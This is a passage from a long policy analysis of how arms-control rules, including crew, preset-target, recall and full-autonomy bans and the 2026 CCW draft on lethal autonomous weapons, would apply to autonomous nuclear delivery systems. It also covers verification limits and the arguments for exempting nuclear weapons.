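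A crew also controls a weapon only until they release it. The B-21 will be able to carry both the B61 nuclear bomb and the AGM-181, a long-range nuclear cruise missile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bombers Need Wider Range of Weapons*. Pilots must fly close to the target to drop the bomb, but the missile can be fired from far away and flies the rest of the way without them. This matters little while the missile's target is preset, but the same two pilots could one day release a missile that searches for its own target.

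No government seems to have proposed a crew rule that would apply to all countries. Russia would have to give up Poseidon, and countries with few submarines could not use uncrewed ones to keep more weapons at sea. Countries would also argue about which weapons the rule covers. If missiles are exempt, Russia could call Poseidon a torpedo and ask for the same treatment, and Burevestnik would be exempt as a missile even though it can stay in the air longer than most bombers.

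### Who may choose the target, and when

A bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June 2026 comes nearest to a preset-target rule. It would ban using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee left this ban out of its draft. "Targeting" could cover both a weapon that picks a ship at sea and a program that helps planners compare possible aim points months before a war, when people have plenty of time to check the result. A rule about delivery needs only to forbid software from choosing a target after launch.

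A strict preset-target rule has the opposite problem, because it would forbid some human choices. The operators of the imagined uncrewed bomber choose its target by radio while it waits. The rule would forbid this because the target was not chosen before take-off, even though people are fully in charge. It would also prevent leaders from diverting the bomber from a city to a military base. A better rule would allow only people to choose or change the target.

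Such a rule also has to define how specific a target must be. If "the carrier group in this area" is enough, Granit would comply, and so might a weapon that searches for an hour. The rule could limit the age of the last human sighting. A carrier sailing at 50 km/h can move about 8 km in ten minutes, so it would still be within a circle of roughly 220 km² (π × 8.3²), which may contain only one ship of that size. After an hour, the circle's area is 36 times as large. No cut-off is obviously right, but a ten-minute limit would allow a weapon like Granit to select its final target and would rule out the carrier-hunting vehicle.

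### Recall or a ban

Cox and Williams suggest limiting only fully autonomous weapons that nobody can recall. Hruby and Miller think this idea may deserve consideration once the technology is more mature. Until then they prefer their own broader ban, because it seems prudent and "likely more verifiable". They also suggest that nuclear states make simple declarations, for example that humans will always authorise nuclear use and that the state will not develop fully autonomous nuclear weapons.

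The two proposals differ on a fully autonomous weapon that obeys a recall order. Cox and Williams would allow it because leaders could still stop it, while Hruby and Miller would ban it because leaders might not know that it had chosen the wrong ship until it was too late. The ban is the safer rule for a weapon that picks its own target. But it does not cover a semi-autonomous weapon that nobody can recall, such as an underwater vehicle two days away from a preset harbour when the war ends.

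Hruby and Miller do not explain why a ban on fully autonomous weapons would be easier to verify than a requirement for recall systems, and the claim is doubtful. One possible reason is that inspectors would have to keep checking the recall system on every weapon, whereas finding a single forbidden weapon would prove a violation of a ban. This reasoning holds if fully autonomous weapons look different from permitted ones, but if they differ only in software, inspectors could examine a forbidden weapon without recognising it. A recall system at least needs a receiver and an antenna, and a state can demonstrate it to observers.

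A recall rule that applied to every nuclear weapon would ban the ballistic missiles on which most nuclear states depend. No government would accept that, and it would make little sense for a limit on autonomy to start with the least autonomous weapons. Cox and Williams avoid this problem by covering only fully autonomous weapons. A rule that covered only weapons that loiter would also avoid it, but would exempt a Poseidon that travels straight to its target for 41 hours, even though there would be plenty of time to recall it.

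The rule could instead depend on travel time. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and a cruise missile flying 2,500 km at 900 km/h takes less than three hours. A recall requirement for journeys longer than six hours would exempt both and cover the uncrewed bomber, Poseidon and Burevestnik's long flights. But an underwater weapon would then have to come up regularly to listen for orders. If it did so every six hours at Poseidon's reported top speed of about 130 km/h, it would travel up to 780 km between checks. Each time it slowed down and raised an antenna, an opponent would have a chance to find it.

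A recall rule also needs to cover what the system does by default when it loses its communications link. An uncrewed bomber that turns back when ordered, but attacks if jamming blocks the order, would satisfy a rule that only required a working radio. The Senate committee's general rules for autonomous weapons would come closer to what is needed, since they would require ways to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control.

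### The five rules applied

The table shows how each rule would treat the test systems from the beginning. "Exempt" means that a weapon falls outside the rule.

| Test system | Human decision | Crew | Preset target | Recall if it loiters | No full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silo-based ballistic missile | Allowed | Exempt as a missile | Allowed | Exempt; banned if the rule covered every weapon | Allowed |
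| Cruise missile that matches terrain | Allowed | Exempt as a missile | Allowed | Exempt | Allowed |
| Underwater vehicle with a preset target | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Exempt unless it waits on the way | Allowed |
| Uncrewed bomber that loiters | Allowed, unless it attacks when it loses its link | Banned | Banned if people choose the target after take-off | Allowed if the link works and the default is safe | Allowed, unless it searches for a target when it loses its link |
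| Underwater vehicle that searches for carriers | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Only the rule that governments have promised to follow allows the carrier-hunting vehicle. However, that rule may prohibit an uncrewed bomber that flies on to its target if its radio fails while it is waiting for a decision. The ban on full autonomy allows such a bomber.

The crew rule bans the most systems, including an underwater vehicle that follows a fixed route with very simple software, so it would be hard to justify on the grounds that AI is unreliable. A better reason for the rule is that long, slow journeys without a crew are hard for an opponent to interpret, whatever software is on board.

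None of the five rules limits how a weapon with a preset target steers. A cruise missile could plan its own path around radars and through a neutral country's airspace and still comply with all of them. States that worry about this could add a rule that the missile must stay inside a corridor that people draw before launch. The missile could still steer around a radar inside the corridor.

### What outsiders can check

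Governments use satellites, radar, ships and intercepted signals to watch each other's weapons, and treaties sometimes let them send inspectors. These methods are good at counting large objects but reveal little about software. SIPRI notes that secrecy severely limits information about AI in nuclear programmes.

| Rule | What outsiders could partly check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision | Public orders and exercises | How the launch system would behave in a war |
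| Crew | Types of aircraft and vessels, cockpits, crew training | Whether anyone is aboard an aircraft that can fly either way |
| Preset target | Whether the weapon carries sensors that could find a moving target | The stored target, and what the software does with the sensor data |
| Recall | Antennas, radio signals, a demonstration | Whether the link is switched on in a crisis, and the lost-link default |
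| No full autonomy | New types of vehicle, some behaviour in tests | Most of the difference between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons |

Norway confirmed Burevestnik's test launch in October 2025, and a foreign radar might in principle have followed every loop of the flight. But the track alone would not show whether the missile followed a route stored in advance or its software chose the turns itself. To tell the difference, an observer would need to know the planned route or see the missile react to something its planners could not have expected. A state that wanted to hide a missile's ability to choose its own route could avoid using it in tests.

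Inspectors could ask to examine the software, but its owner would have good reasons to refuse, since the program might contain the targets and the route and would show an opponent how to deceive the sensors. A less intrusive method would be to record a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the software and changes if anyone alters a single line. Inspectors could compare fingerprints on later visits without reading the program. A match would show that the software was the same, but not what it does. Inspectors would also have to trust the computer that calculated the fingerprint, and technicians could load a different version the day after the visit.

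Hidden violations are much harder to catch than visible ones. Suppose a state has 100 uncrewed bombers, ten of them break a rule, and inspectors inspect ten at random. If the violation is a physical part that inspectors always notice, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91), or about 67 per cent. If it is a software change that they notice only one time in ten, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

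Demonstrations of recall also have limits. If observers watched 30 test weapons turn back on command without a failure, they could be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of thumb used earlier for false alarms, that the failure rate was below about 10 per cent. This would apply only to test conditions, with no jamming or damage to headquarters. The owner would probably also refuse to show how the recall signal works, in case the other side learned to send it.

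Arms control faced a similar difficulty in the 1970s, when a bomber armed with long-range cruise missiles could look much like one without them. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this by requiring visible differences connected to what the aircraft could do. A rule on nuclear delivery could use the same method. A missile meant to hit silos does not need a seeker that can find ships, so states could agree to build it without one. Such a rule would be harder to apply to an underwater vehicle, because the sonar that helps it avoid wrecks could also help it find a vessel.

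Rules also differ in how quickly a state could break them after deciding to. A state might replace the software in hours. The B-21's design could allow a state to remove the crew fairly quickly, but a new class of submarine takes years to build and is visible in the shipyard. Rules about vehicles therefore give other states more warning than rules about software.

AI may make some of this easier. Hruby and Miller expect that software continuously analysing satellite images will detect forbidden nuclear activity earlier. Saalman cites Chinese academics who also expect AI to help verify arms control agreements. These systems could find a new launch site or count the vehicles at a base, but they would be no better than a human analyst at determining what is inside a guidance computer.

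National checks can be more thorough, because a government can test its own weapons. The Senate committee's draft would require the military to keep records of how its autonomous weapons select targets, and to collect reports of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to make sure that the weapons work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. But the administration's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Foreign governments would also have no right to see the results.

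### After New START

New START, the last remaining treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It covered land-based and submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. It never covered Poseidon or Burevestnik, which is a ground-launched cruise missile, so its expiry did not remove any limits on either weapon.

New START did offer a formal way to propose including Poseidon and Burevestnik. If one country believed that the other was developing a new kind of strategic weapon, it could raise the matter in a joint commission. Russia could still have refused to include them.

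The treaty also gave each side up to 18 inspections a year and regular data on the other's missiles and bombers. Most of this had stopped before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Inspectors counted missiles, bombers and warheads but did not examine guidance software, so even fully restoring these measures would not show whether a weapon was autonomous.

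A successor to New START looks distant. The NPT review conference failed in May 2026, the third in a row to do so. Dawn's *Nuclear non-proliferation, disarmament talks fail* (2026) reports that negotiators had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on replacing the treaty.

If the United States and Russia negotiate again, they could limit the number of Poseidons without first agreeing on what the weapon's software may do. The submarine Belgorod can carry six, and other governments can see from space when more submarines are being built, so a cap on the submarines would also cap how many Poseidons are ready for use at sea. Burevestnik would be harder to count because it is less than ten metres long and does not need a submarine, though inspectors could watch its launch and storage sites. Russia would probably want limits on American missile defences in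 return, since Putin presented both weapons as an answer to them.

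## Whether the draft rules on autonomous weapons cover nuclear weapons

A new treaty between the United States and Russia seems a long way off, but both countries take part in the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in Geneva. In September 2026 the talks produced an agreed description of these weapons and a list of measures to control them. The description leaves out most nuclear weapons because people choose the targets, and the treaty under which the talks are held may exclude the rest. If the description did cover nuclear weapons, it could be a starting point for a limit on autonomous delivery.

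### A treaty on conventional weapons

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from the early 1980s and has 128 member states. The convention provides a general framework, and its five protocols cover particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Their work on LAWS began in 2013, when they agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They created a formal expert group in 2016. In 2023 they gave it three years to draft elements of an "instrument", which in diplomacy means an agreed document, whether binding or not.

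### The draft of December 2025

The group worked from a "rolling text", which its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

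This description opens with the words "Within the scope of the application of the CCW" in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording that they have not all accepted. A state that wanted to exclude nuclear weapons could rely on this phrase, since the treaty's title mentions only conventional weapons.

But the draft does not settle whether this phrase excludes nuclear weapons, and the CCW never defines a conventional weapon. The treaty's first article, headed "Scope of application", lists the kinds of armed conflict in which the treaty applies and does not mention kinds of weapon. If the bracketed words are read with that article, they would limit the description to armed conflict and still cover nuclear weapons. Most governments probably assume that the words should be read with the treaty's title and its five protocols, none of which is about nuclear weapons. That reading would exclude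 nuclear weapons.

Another clause allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later but does not name any. A nuclear state could use it to request an exemption for its missiles, and a navy could equally use it to request one for the automatic guns that defend its ships. The clause exempts nothing by itself, and a weapon already outside the CCW would not need an exemption.

A nuclear weapon outside the draft's description of LAWS would still be subject to the ordinary law of war. The draft affirms that this law governs all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". The International Court of Justice used almost the same words in its 1996 opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. The only question in Geneva is therefore whether the additional rules for LAWS would also apply to nuclear weapons.

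### What changed by September

The expert group adopted its final report at the end of its last session. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The official date is 4 September 2026, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The chair had suggested stopping the clock, a custom that lets diplomats finish after their deadline.

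Paragraph 25 now contains the description of LAWS, which the international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes and analyses in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under the new wording, a LAWS consists of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and lethally engage a target without an operator intervening.

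The phrase "operating together" replaced "functionally integrated". Sari thinks the older wording counted a component as part of the system only if the weapon needed it to function. For example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording could also cover a loose network in which different sensors and computers find the target each time. The chair told delegations that the two versions mean the same thing, but Sari doubts this.

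This change could matter for nuclear weapons that hunt mobile launchers. Suppose software on a satellite network finds a launcher and sends its coordinates to a cruise missile already in the air, and nobody checks them. The missile cannot recognise a target and only flies to the coordinates. But the satellites, software and missile together have identified, selected and engaged a target, so the combination would fit the description even though the missile alone would not. The combination would not fit the description if an officer chose the launcher from a list that the software proposed. SIPRI noted that an earlier version of the rolling text did not cover software that only supports human decisions about targets.

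Delegations argued at length over the reference to loss of life, but it hardly affects whether the draft rules cover nuclear weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that some critics objected in 2025 that lethality is an effect of a weapon rather than a characteristic of it. Under the compromise, a weapon that can kill is still a LAWS when its use kills nobody, so a nuclear warhead would not be excluded just because it exploded over an empty stretch of sea.

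The most important change for nuclear weapons is an exception for targets that people have chosen. Under the December draft, a weapon could be a LAWS even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. By September, the same passage had a second sentence, which excludes a system when the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack have themselves determined the specific target or specific group of targets.

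The formula that Sari quotes does not include the bracketed words about the CCW's scope. That may make little practical difference, because the chair described the characterization as one within the framework of the CCW when presenting the report to CCW members a week later, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The clause on future changes survived in some form, since Türkiye said on the last day that it left room for future understandings.

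### A specific target or a category

A few hours before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood paragraph 25. The United Nations publishes speech-recognition transcripts of these meetings, but they are unofficial and contain obvious errors, so a paraphrase is safer than a quotation.

The chair explained that the test is what a system can do, not its main function or the purpose of its design. The group had considered proposals based on those criteria and had not adopted them. A state therefore could not keep a weapon outside the description by declaring that its search software was only for emergencies.

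The chair also explained that, under the exception, a specific group of targets is one the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If people give the weapon only a category and the software decides which objects in that category to attack, the weapon is still a LAWS.

Norway had given examples three days earlier, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). An enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. A convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group, even if nobody has singled out the individual tanks. But three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield are not a group in this sense, even if the attackers know exactly who they are.

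By this standard, the Soviet Granit missile would fall outside the description when fired at a carrier group that people had just located. Its software apparently chose a ship, but people had picked out the group. At least for the Geneva talks, then, the group counts as the target rather than the ship.

It is harder to say how long a human choice remains valid. Brazil and the United Kingdom wanted the exception to apply only if people had also determined the circumstances of the engagement, and the United States suggested adding the timing of the attack. Israel objected to adding the moment of engagement because it considered the critical question to be who chooses the target. China pointed out that some weapons since the First World War wait for something to set them off, so their users cannot know in advance when they will attack. Singapore added that nobody can determine the circumstances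 of an attack, since the weather may change or the enemy may move, and proposed that attackers should take the expected circumstances into account.

A nuclear weapon that travels for days would be much harder to classify under these proposals than a drone that flies for 20 minutes. Suppose people identify a carrier group and send an underwater vehicle after it. Three days later, the group could be 3,600 km away if it sailed at 50 km/h, perhaps with different escorts. If only the original choice matters, the vehicle is still attacking a specific group that people determined. If people must also determine the timing or circumstances, the exception probably doesn't cover the vehicle, because they could not have known where or when the attack would happen. When the chair explained the exception on the last day, he mentioned only who had chosen the targets.

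An exception based only on the target would also exempt an uncrewed bomber that attacks a preset target when its radio link fails, even though nobody chose when it would attack.

### The five test systems

The table shows how paragraph 25, as the chair explained it, applies to the test systems. The second column gives the result based on what each weapon does, regardless of its warhead. The last column gives the result if the CCW covers only conventional weapons.

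| Test system | By function alone | Reason | With the CCW limited to conventional weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo-based ballistic missile | Not a LAWS | People chose a specific target | Not covered |
| Cruise missile that matches terrain | Not a LAWS | People chose a specific target; the software only recognises the ground | Not covered |
| Underwater vehicle with a preset target | Not a LAWS | People chose a specific target, even if days earlier | Not covered |
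| Uncrewed bomber that loiters | Not a LAWS while people choose the target; a LAWS if it searches for one after losing its link | Depends on the lost-link default | Not covered |
| Underwater vehicle that searches for carriers | A LAWS | Software chooses a ship from a category | Not covered |

If only function counts, the description in the draft rules divides the test systems in the same way as the classification into semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. The CCW's scope would change the result only for the carrier-hunting vehicle and for a bomber that searches for its own target. Poseidon probably has a preset target, so it would fall outside the description whatever the CCW's scope. North Korea is not a party to the CCW, so CCW rules would not bind it, whatever Haeil can do.

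The carrier-hunting vehicle could fall outside the description if its orders named one carrier instead of "any enemy carrier in this sea", which is a category. A named carrier is as specific a target as a vehicle with a known licence plate. The carrier-hunting vehicle would still have to search for days and distinguish that ship from every tanker it met, and its false alarm rate would be no lower. A navy with several such vehicles could assign each one a different named carrier, and arguably none of them would be a LAWS.

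The exception also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a weapon fits the description of a LAWS. The same weapon could fit it in one attack but not in another, depending partly on its operators' orders, which no foreign inspector would see.

Limiting the rules to conventional weapons would cause a different problem for weapons that can carry either type of warhead. A search vehicle with a conventional warhead would be a LAWS. If technicians replaced the warhead with a nuclear one without changing the software, the rules would no longer cover the vehicle. A state could argue that the capability test still applies because the vehicle could carry a conventional warhead. Its opponent could reply that the treaty excludes nuclear weapons, whatever else the vehicle could carry.

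### Anticipating the effects

If the rules did apply to a long-range nuclear weapon, its operators would have trouble meeting some of them. For example, the December draft prohibits using a LAWS if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires.

The effects of a nuclear weapon depend partly on the weather when it explodes. Suppose the wind carries fallout 480 km in 12 hours, and the attackers' forecast of the wind direction was wrong by 20 degrees. The fallout would then be about 480 × sin 20°, or 164 km, to one side of the path they expected. A missile that arrives in half an hour leaves little time for the forecast to go wrong, but a vehicle that searches for a week could explode in weather nobody could have predicted at launch, and hundreds of kilometres from where its operators expected.

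Much of this difficulty comes from the warhead, since fallout also spreads with the wind when a crew drops the bomb. Autonomy adds uncertainty about where and when the warhead will explode. A state could reduce that uncertainty by ordering the vehicle to attack only ships far from land, though radioactive material can still drift a long way.

### Limits on time and area

The December draft also lists limits on duration, area, types of target and number of engagements as ways to control a weapon's effects, but it gives no figures. A vehicle that travels at 50 km/h for three days could end up anywhere within 3,600 km of its starting point, an area of about 41 million km², or roughly four times the area of Europe. An area limit that large would satisfy the wording but hardly restrict the weapon.

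A smaller area would be more useful if the vehicle could reliably stay inside it. Suppose the operators allow attacks only in a square 200 km wide, and the vehicle's estimated position is wrong by 25 km. If it tries to search the whole square, an eighth of the area it covers will be outside. In a square 50 km wide, the same error would put half of the search outside. Smaller areas therefore require much better navigation.

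Another measure would restrict LAWS to attacking military objects. The carrier-hunting vehicle might meet this requirement more easily than a weapon aimed at a harbour, because an aircraft carrier on the open ocean is clearly military and has few civilians nearby, while a harbour usually has a city around it. But the measure would not apply to the harbour weapon, which has a preset target and so would not be a LAWS.

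The draft would also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention. This rule need not stop the weapon from planning its own route. Before the September adoption, Türkiye recorded its understanding that a similar paragraph in the final text still allows autonomous navigation and self-protection within limits a person has authorised. Under that reading, a cruise missile could avoid a radar its planners did not know about.

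### Switching the weapon off

Under the draft, states should make sure that people can deactivate a LAWS in time, "and/or" equip it to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because either measure is enough, this is easier to satisfy than a recall rule. An underwater weapon that no radio signal can reach could comply by carrying a timer that disarms its warhead after 72 hours. But if leaders agreed a ceasefire 10 hours after launch, they could not deactivate the weapon early, and it would remain dangerous for another 62 hours.

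The duty would also not cover many of the weapons for which it matters most. A nuclear-armed vehicle two days from a preset harbour is not a LAWS under the draft rules, so its owner would not have to provide any way to stop it. The same would be true of the bomber that continues to its preset target when its link fails, if having a person choose the target beforehand is enough for the exception.

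### What the final report left out

The September report is weaker than the December draft. Human Rights Watch found that the report still requires human control and judgement and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. But it no longer refers to design and development, and it omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those omissions would matter for nuclear delivery, because unpredictable software is one of the main reasons to limit autonomous delivery systems.

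Under the December draft, states were also to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring any LAWS that could not be used lawfully. The chair removed this paragraph the day before the adoption, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

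A rule about use covers much of what matters for conventional drones, because armies use them every day. Nuclear states build their weapons and keep them ready, but nobody has used one in war since 1945. A rule that applied only to use would therefore do little to slow the development of autonomous nuclear weapons, although it might influence military lawyers who review new designs.

None of these measures is binding, and turning them into law would take a further agreement. Before joining the consensus, Türkiye stressed that the report creates no new legal obligations and that its references to human control do not require constant direct control.

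### Silence on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons seem to have hardly come up in the debate. On the morning of 1 September, Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Canada, Belgium, Singapore, South Africa, Denmark, South Korea and China discussed the description of LAWS without mentioning nuclear weapons. The chair did not mention them when he explained the revised draft on 3 September or when he recorded the group's understanding the next day. Nor did Russia, the United Kingdom, Austria or China when they commented on the finished report a week later.

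A delegation may still have raised the matter, because the chair also held many informal consultations, including several on the description of LAWS and on human control, and these have less of a public record. In a working paper before the session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged states not to weaken the description or reduce its scope. That would count against a new exemption for nuclear weapons, but it would not bring them under the rules if the CCW's scope already excludes them.

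The silence has at least two plausible explanations. Delegations may have assumed that a treaty on conventional weapons does not apply to nuclear ones. Or they may have preferred not to ask, because an explicit answer could have prevented consensus. In either case, the record offers little evidence that the group clearly decided to include or exclude nuclear weapons.

### The mandate of November 2026

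The report went to the CCW's review conference, which opened on 16 November. Russia held up the conference on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Later that week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

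*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this proposal became weaker. On Friday, the proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a text under which states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to this wording. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

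The expert group has a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to the legal news site Jurist, states will decide only after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The Red Cross committee regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

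Russia argues that the existing law of war already applies fully to weapons with AI, and sees no convincing reason for further restrictions. In September it told CCW members that LAWS have major advantages, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep humans in control. The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. Human Rights Watch blames both countries for weakening the September report, and Løvold blames them for the result in November.

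Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. They argue that governments did not write the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. During the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. China was more cautious in September, when it supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

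The group is unlikely to decide by 2028 whether the rules cover nuclear weapons, because it works by consensus. Any nuclear state could block wording that includes its nuclear weapons, and any other member could block wording that exempts them. The easiest compromise would be to leave the scope vague, as the existing drafts do.

Løvold thinks states that are serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. The CCW's limits would not automatically apply to a separate treaty, so its drafters would have more reason to say openly whether it covered nuclear weapons. States could also adopt it without Russian or American consent. But neither country would have to join, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

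## The arguments for exempting and for including nuclear weapons

If the Geneva drafts stay vague about nuclear weapons, governments will eventually have to argue about whether they cover these weapons. Delegations have hardly mentioned the subject so far, so anyone looking for the arguments on either side has to piece them together from states' comments on related questions and from older disputes over nuclear weapons and the law of war.

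### Conventional weapons only

The simplest argument for an exemption is that the CCW deals with conventional weapons. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that wants strict rules on autonomous weapons, defines conventional weapons in its guide *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* as those that do not derive from chemical, nuclear or biological sources. According to the United Nations transcript, China reminded the expert group on 31 August 2026 to discuss LAWS within the CCW's framework, though it did not mention nuclear weapons.

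But even if the CCW's members are the wrong people to stop a nuclear weapon from choosing its own target, that is no reason to allow the weapon to do so.

Nuclear states have also been reluctant to rely on such assumptions in the past. Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that expanded the protection of civilians in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wrote the first draft, said it did not intend to deal with nuclear weapons. Several Western governments still recorded their own understanding. The British government stated that the rules introduced by the protocol "apply exclusively to conventional weapons" and do not regulate or prohibit the use of nuclear weapons, according to Hansard (1998), the official record of the British parliament. France made a similar declaration when it joined in 2001. Some NATO members without their own nuclear weapons, including Germany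 and Italy, also made similar declarations. The United States recorded the same understanding when it signed in December 1977. It then delayed sending the treaty to the Senate, according to the ILA American Branch (2015), a group of international lawyers, and has never ratified it. Russia and China joined without a nuclear declaration.

The British military manual, as summarised in *Published national doctrines of nuclear weapon states*, applies the general principles of the law of war to nuclear weapons as it does to other weapons, but not the rules that the protocol introduced. The duty to distinguish warships from fishing boats predates the protocol, so it applies to nuclear weapons. Lawyers often count the protocol's ban on reprisals against civilians among the new rules. That ban matters for deterrence because a second strike on cities could look like such a reprisal.

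Critics doubt that a state can exempt its nuclear weapons just by calling the exemption an interpretation. Gaudreau, who studied the declarations to the protocol for the *International Review of the Red Cross*, explains that a statement that excludes or changes a rule's usual legal effect is a reservation, whatever the state calls it, and the law on reservations applies to it. LCNP, an American lawyers' group, uses this reasoning in *The French “Interpretative Declaration” Regarding Nuclear Weapons* against France's attempt to keep nuclear weapons outside the war crimes provisions of the International Criminal Court's statute. The statute allows no reservations, so LCNP considers the declaration void.

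A binding protocol on LAWS would raise the same issue. If it allows reservations, each nuclear state could try to exempt its own weapons when it joins. Forbidding reservations would give the nuclear states a much stronger reason to demand an exemption in the text itself.

### What the nuclear states would accept

Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states belong to the CCW (North Korea does not), and each can block a decision. An attempt to regulate their arsenals could therefore end the talks. No state seems to have threatened to block the talks on LAWS for this reason, but Ukraine made the general point on 31 August that an instrument will be effective only if states are ready to accept it. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a paper by the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, stresses that the CCW's members include all the major military powers, unlike those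 of some other weapons treaties.

An exemption might then be a reasonable compromise. States would give up a rule on autonomous nuclear weapons, which nobody is known to have deployed, and might in return get rules on conventional drones, which armies already use by the thousand.

Exempting nuclear weapons may not win the support of nuclear-armed states. Russia rejects any additional restrictions on LAWS, so it would probably oppose binding rules with or without the exemption. The nuclear-armed states also do not act as a bloc. France and Pakistan joined a statement on 31 August that called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. They may have assumed that the draft did not cover their nuclear weapons, so it is hard to predict how they would respond if it did.

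The threat to leave the CCW is less serious than the threat to block a new protocol. Members choose which new protocols to join, so a government that disliked the rules on LAWS could reject them and stay in the convention. Supporters of a strong treaty would gain most from an exemption by offering it late, in exchange for a nuclear state's agreement to everything else, and would gain little by offering it now.

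### Leaving deterrence to nuclear states

A third reason for an exemption is that limits on nuclear weapons usually involve a trade, such as limits on Poseidon in return for limits on missile defences, and most CCW members have nothing comparable to offer. Nuclear states may also be more willing to discuss what a weapon does when it loses contact, and whether it can be recalled, with a few rivals than with the whole CCW membership.

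Some researchers favour such talks, though not necessarily an exemption in Geneva. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams suggested that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council make emerging technology a standing item on their annual agenda. Hruby and Miller also want discussions among experts and military officers. They suggest cooperation could begin with less sensitive subjects, such as the physical security of weapons and technical standards for testing AI. Their proposed ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons would be a stand-alone nuclear agreement.

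However, talks among the five would leave out India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. India may not want to take part, since Saalman describes a concerted refusal by Indian envoys to the UN to discuss the connection between AI and nuclear issues. States without nuclear weapons would also be left out, even though a nuclear vehicle that drifts off course could explode in one of their harbours.

Supporters of inclusion can add that separate nuclear talks may never come. New START has expired without a successor, and three NPT reviews in a row have failed. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found unanimously that states must pursue nuclear disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion, but after thirty years they have not reached one.

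But the record in Geneva is not much better, since more than a decade of talks there has produced no binding result. Nuclear states can also move quickly when their leaders want to. The United States and China made their statement on human control only six months after their first talks on AI. A joint promise that only people will choose nuclear targets would not need the consent of 128 governments.

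### Could limits make other nuclear weapons look acceptable?

Opponents of nuclear weapons might also want an exemption, because a rule that people must choose a nuclear weapon's target could suggest that a nuclear strike is acceptable when they do. No government appears to have made this argument in the LAWS talks, but it would fit the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its parties to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It makes no exception for weapons under close human control, so its parties have already given up autonomous nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026) assesses 197 states against these prohibitions, including states that have not joined. Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama are parties, and they also help lead the campaign for a protocol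 on lethal autonomous weapons systems. They would have good reason to reject wording that seemed to approve of some nuclear weapons.

The history of landmines suggests that partial limits need not prevent a later ban. In 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. A year later, many of the same governments adopted a separate treaty that did, partly because they were disappointed with the 1996 rules. A LAWS agreement could also state that limits on one kind of nuclear weapon imply no approval of the rest. Exempting nuclear weapons carries a similar risk, because a treaty that forbade machines to choose targets except in nuclear strikes could seem to accept nuclear weapons.

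### Same software, different warhead

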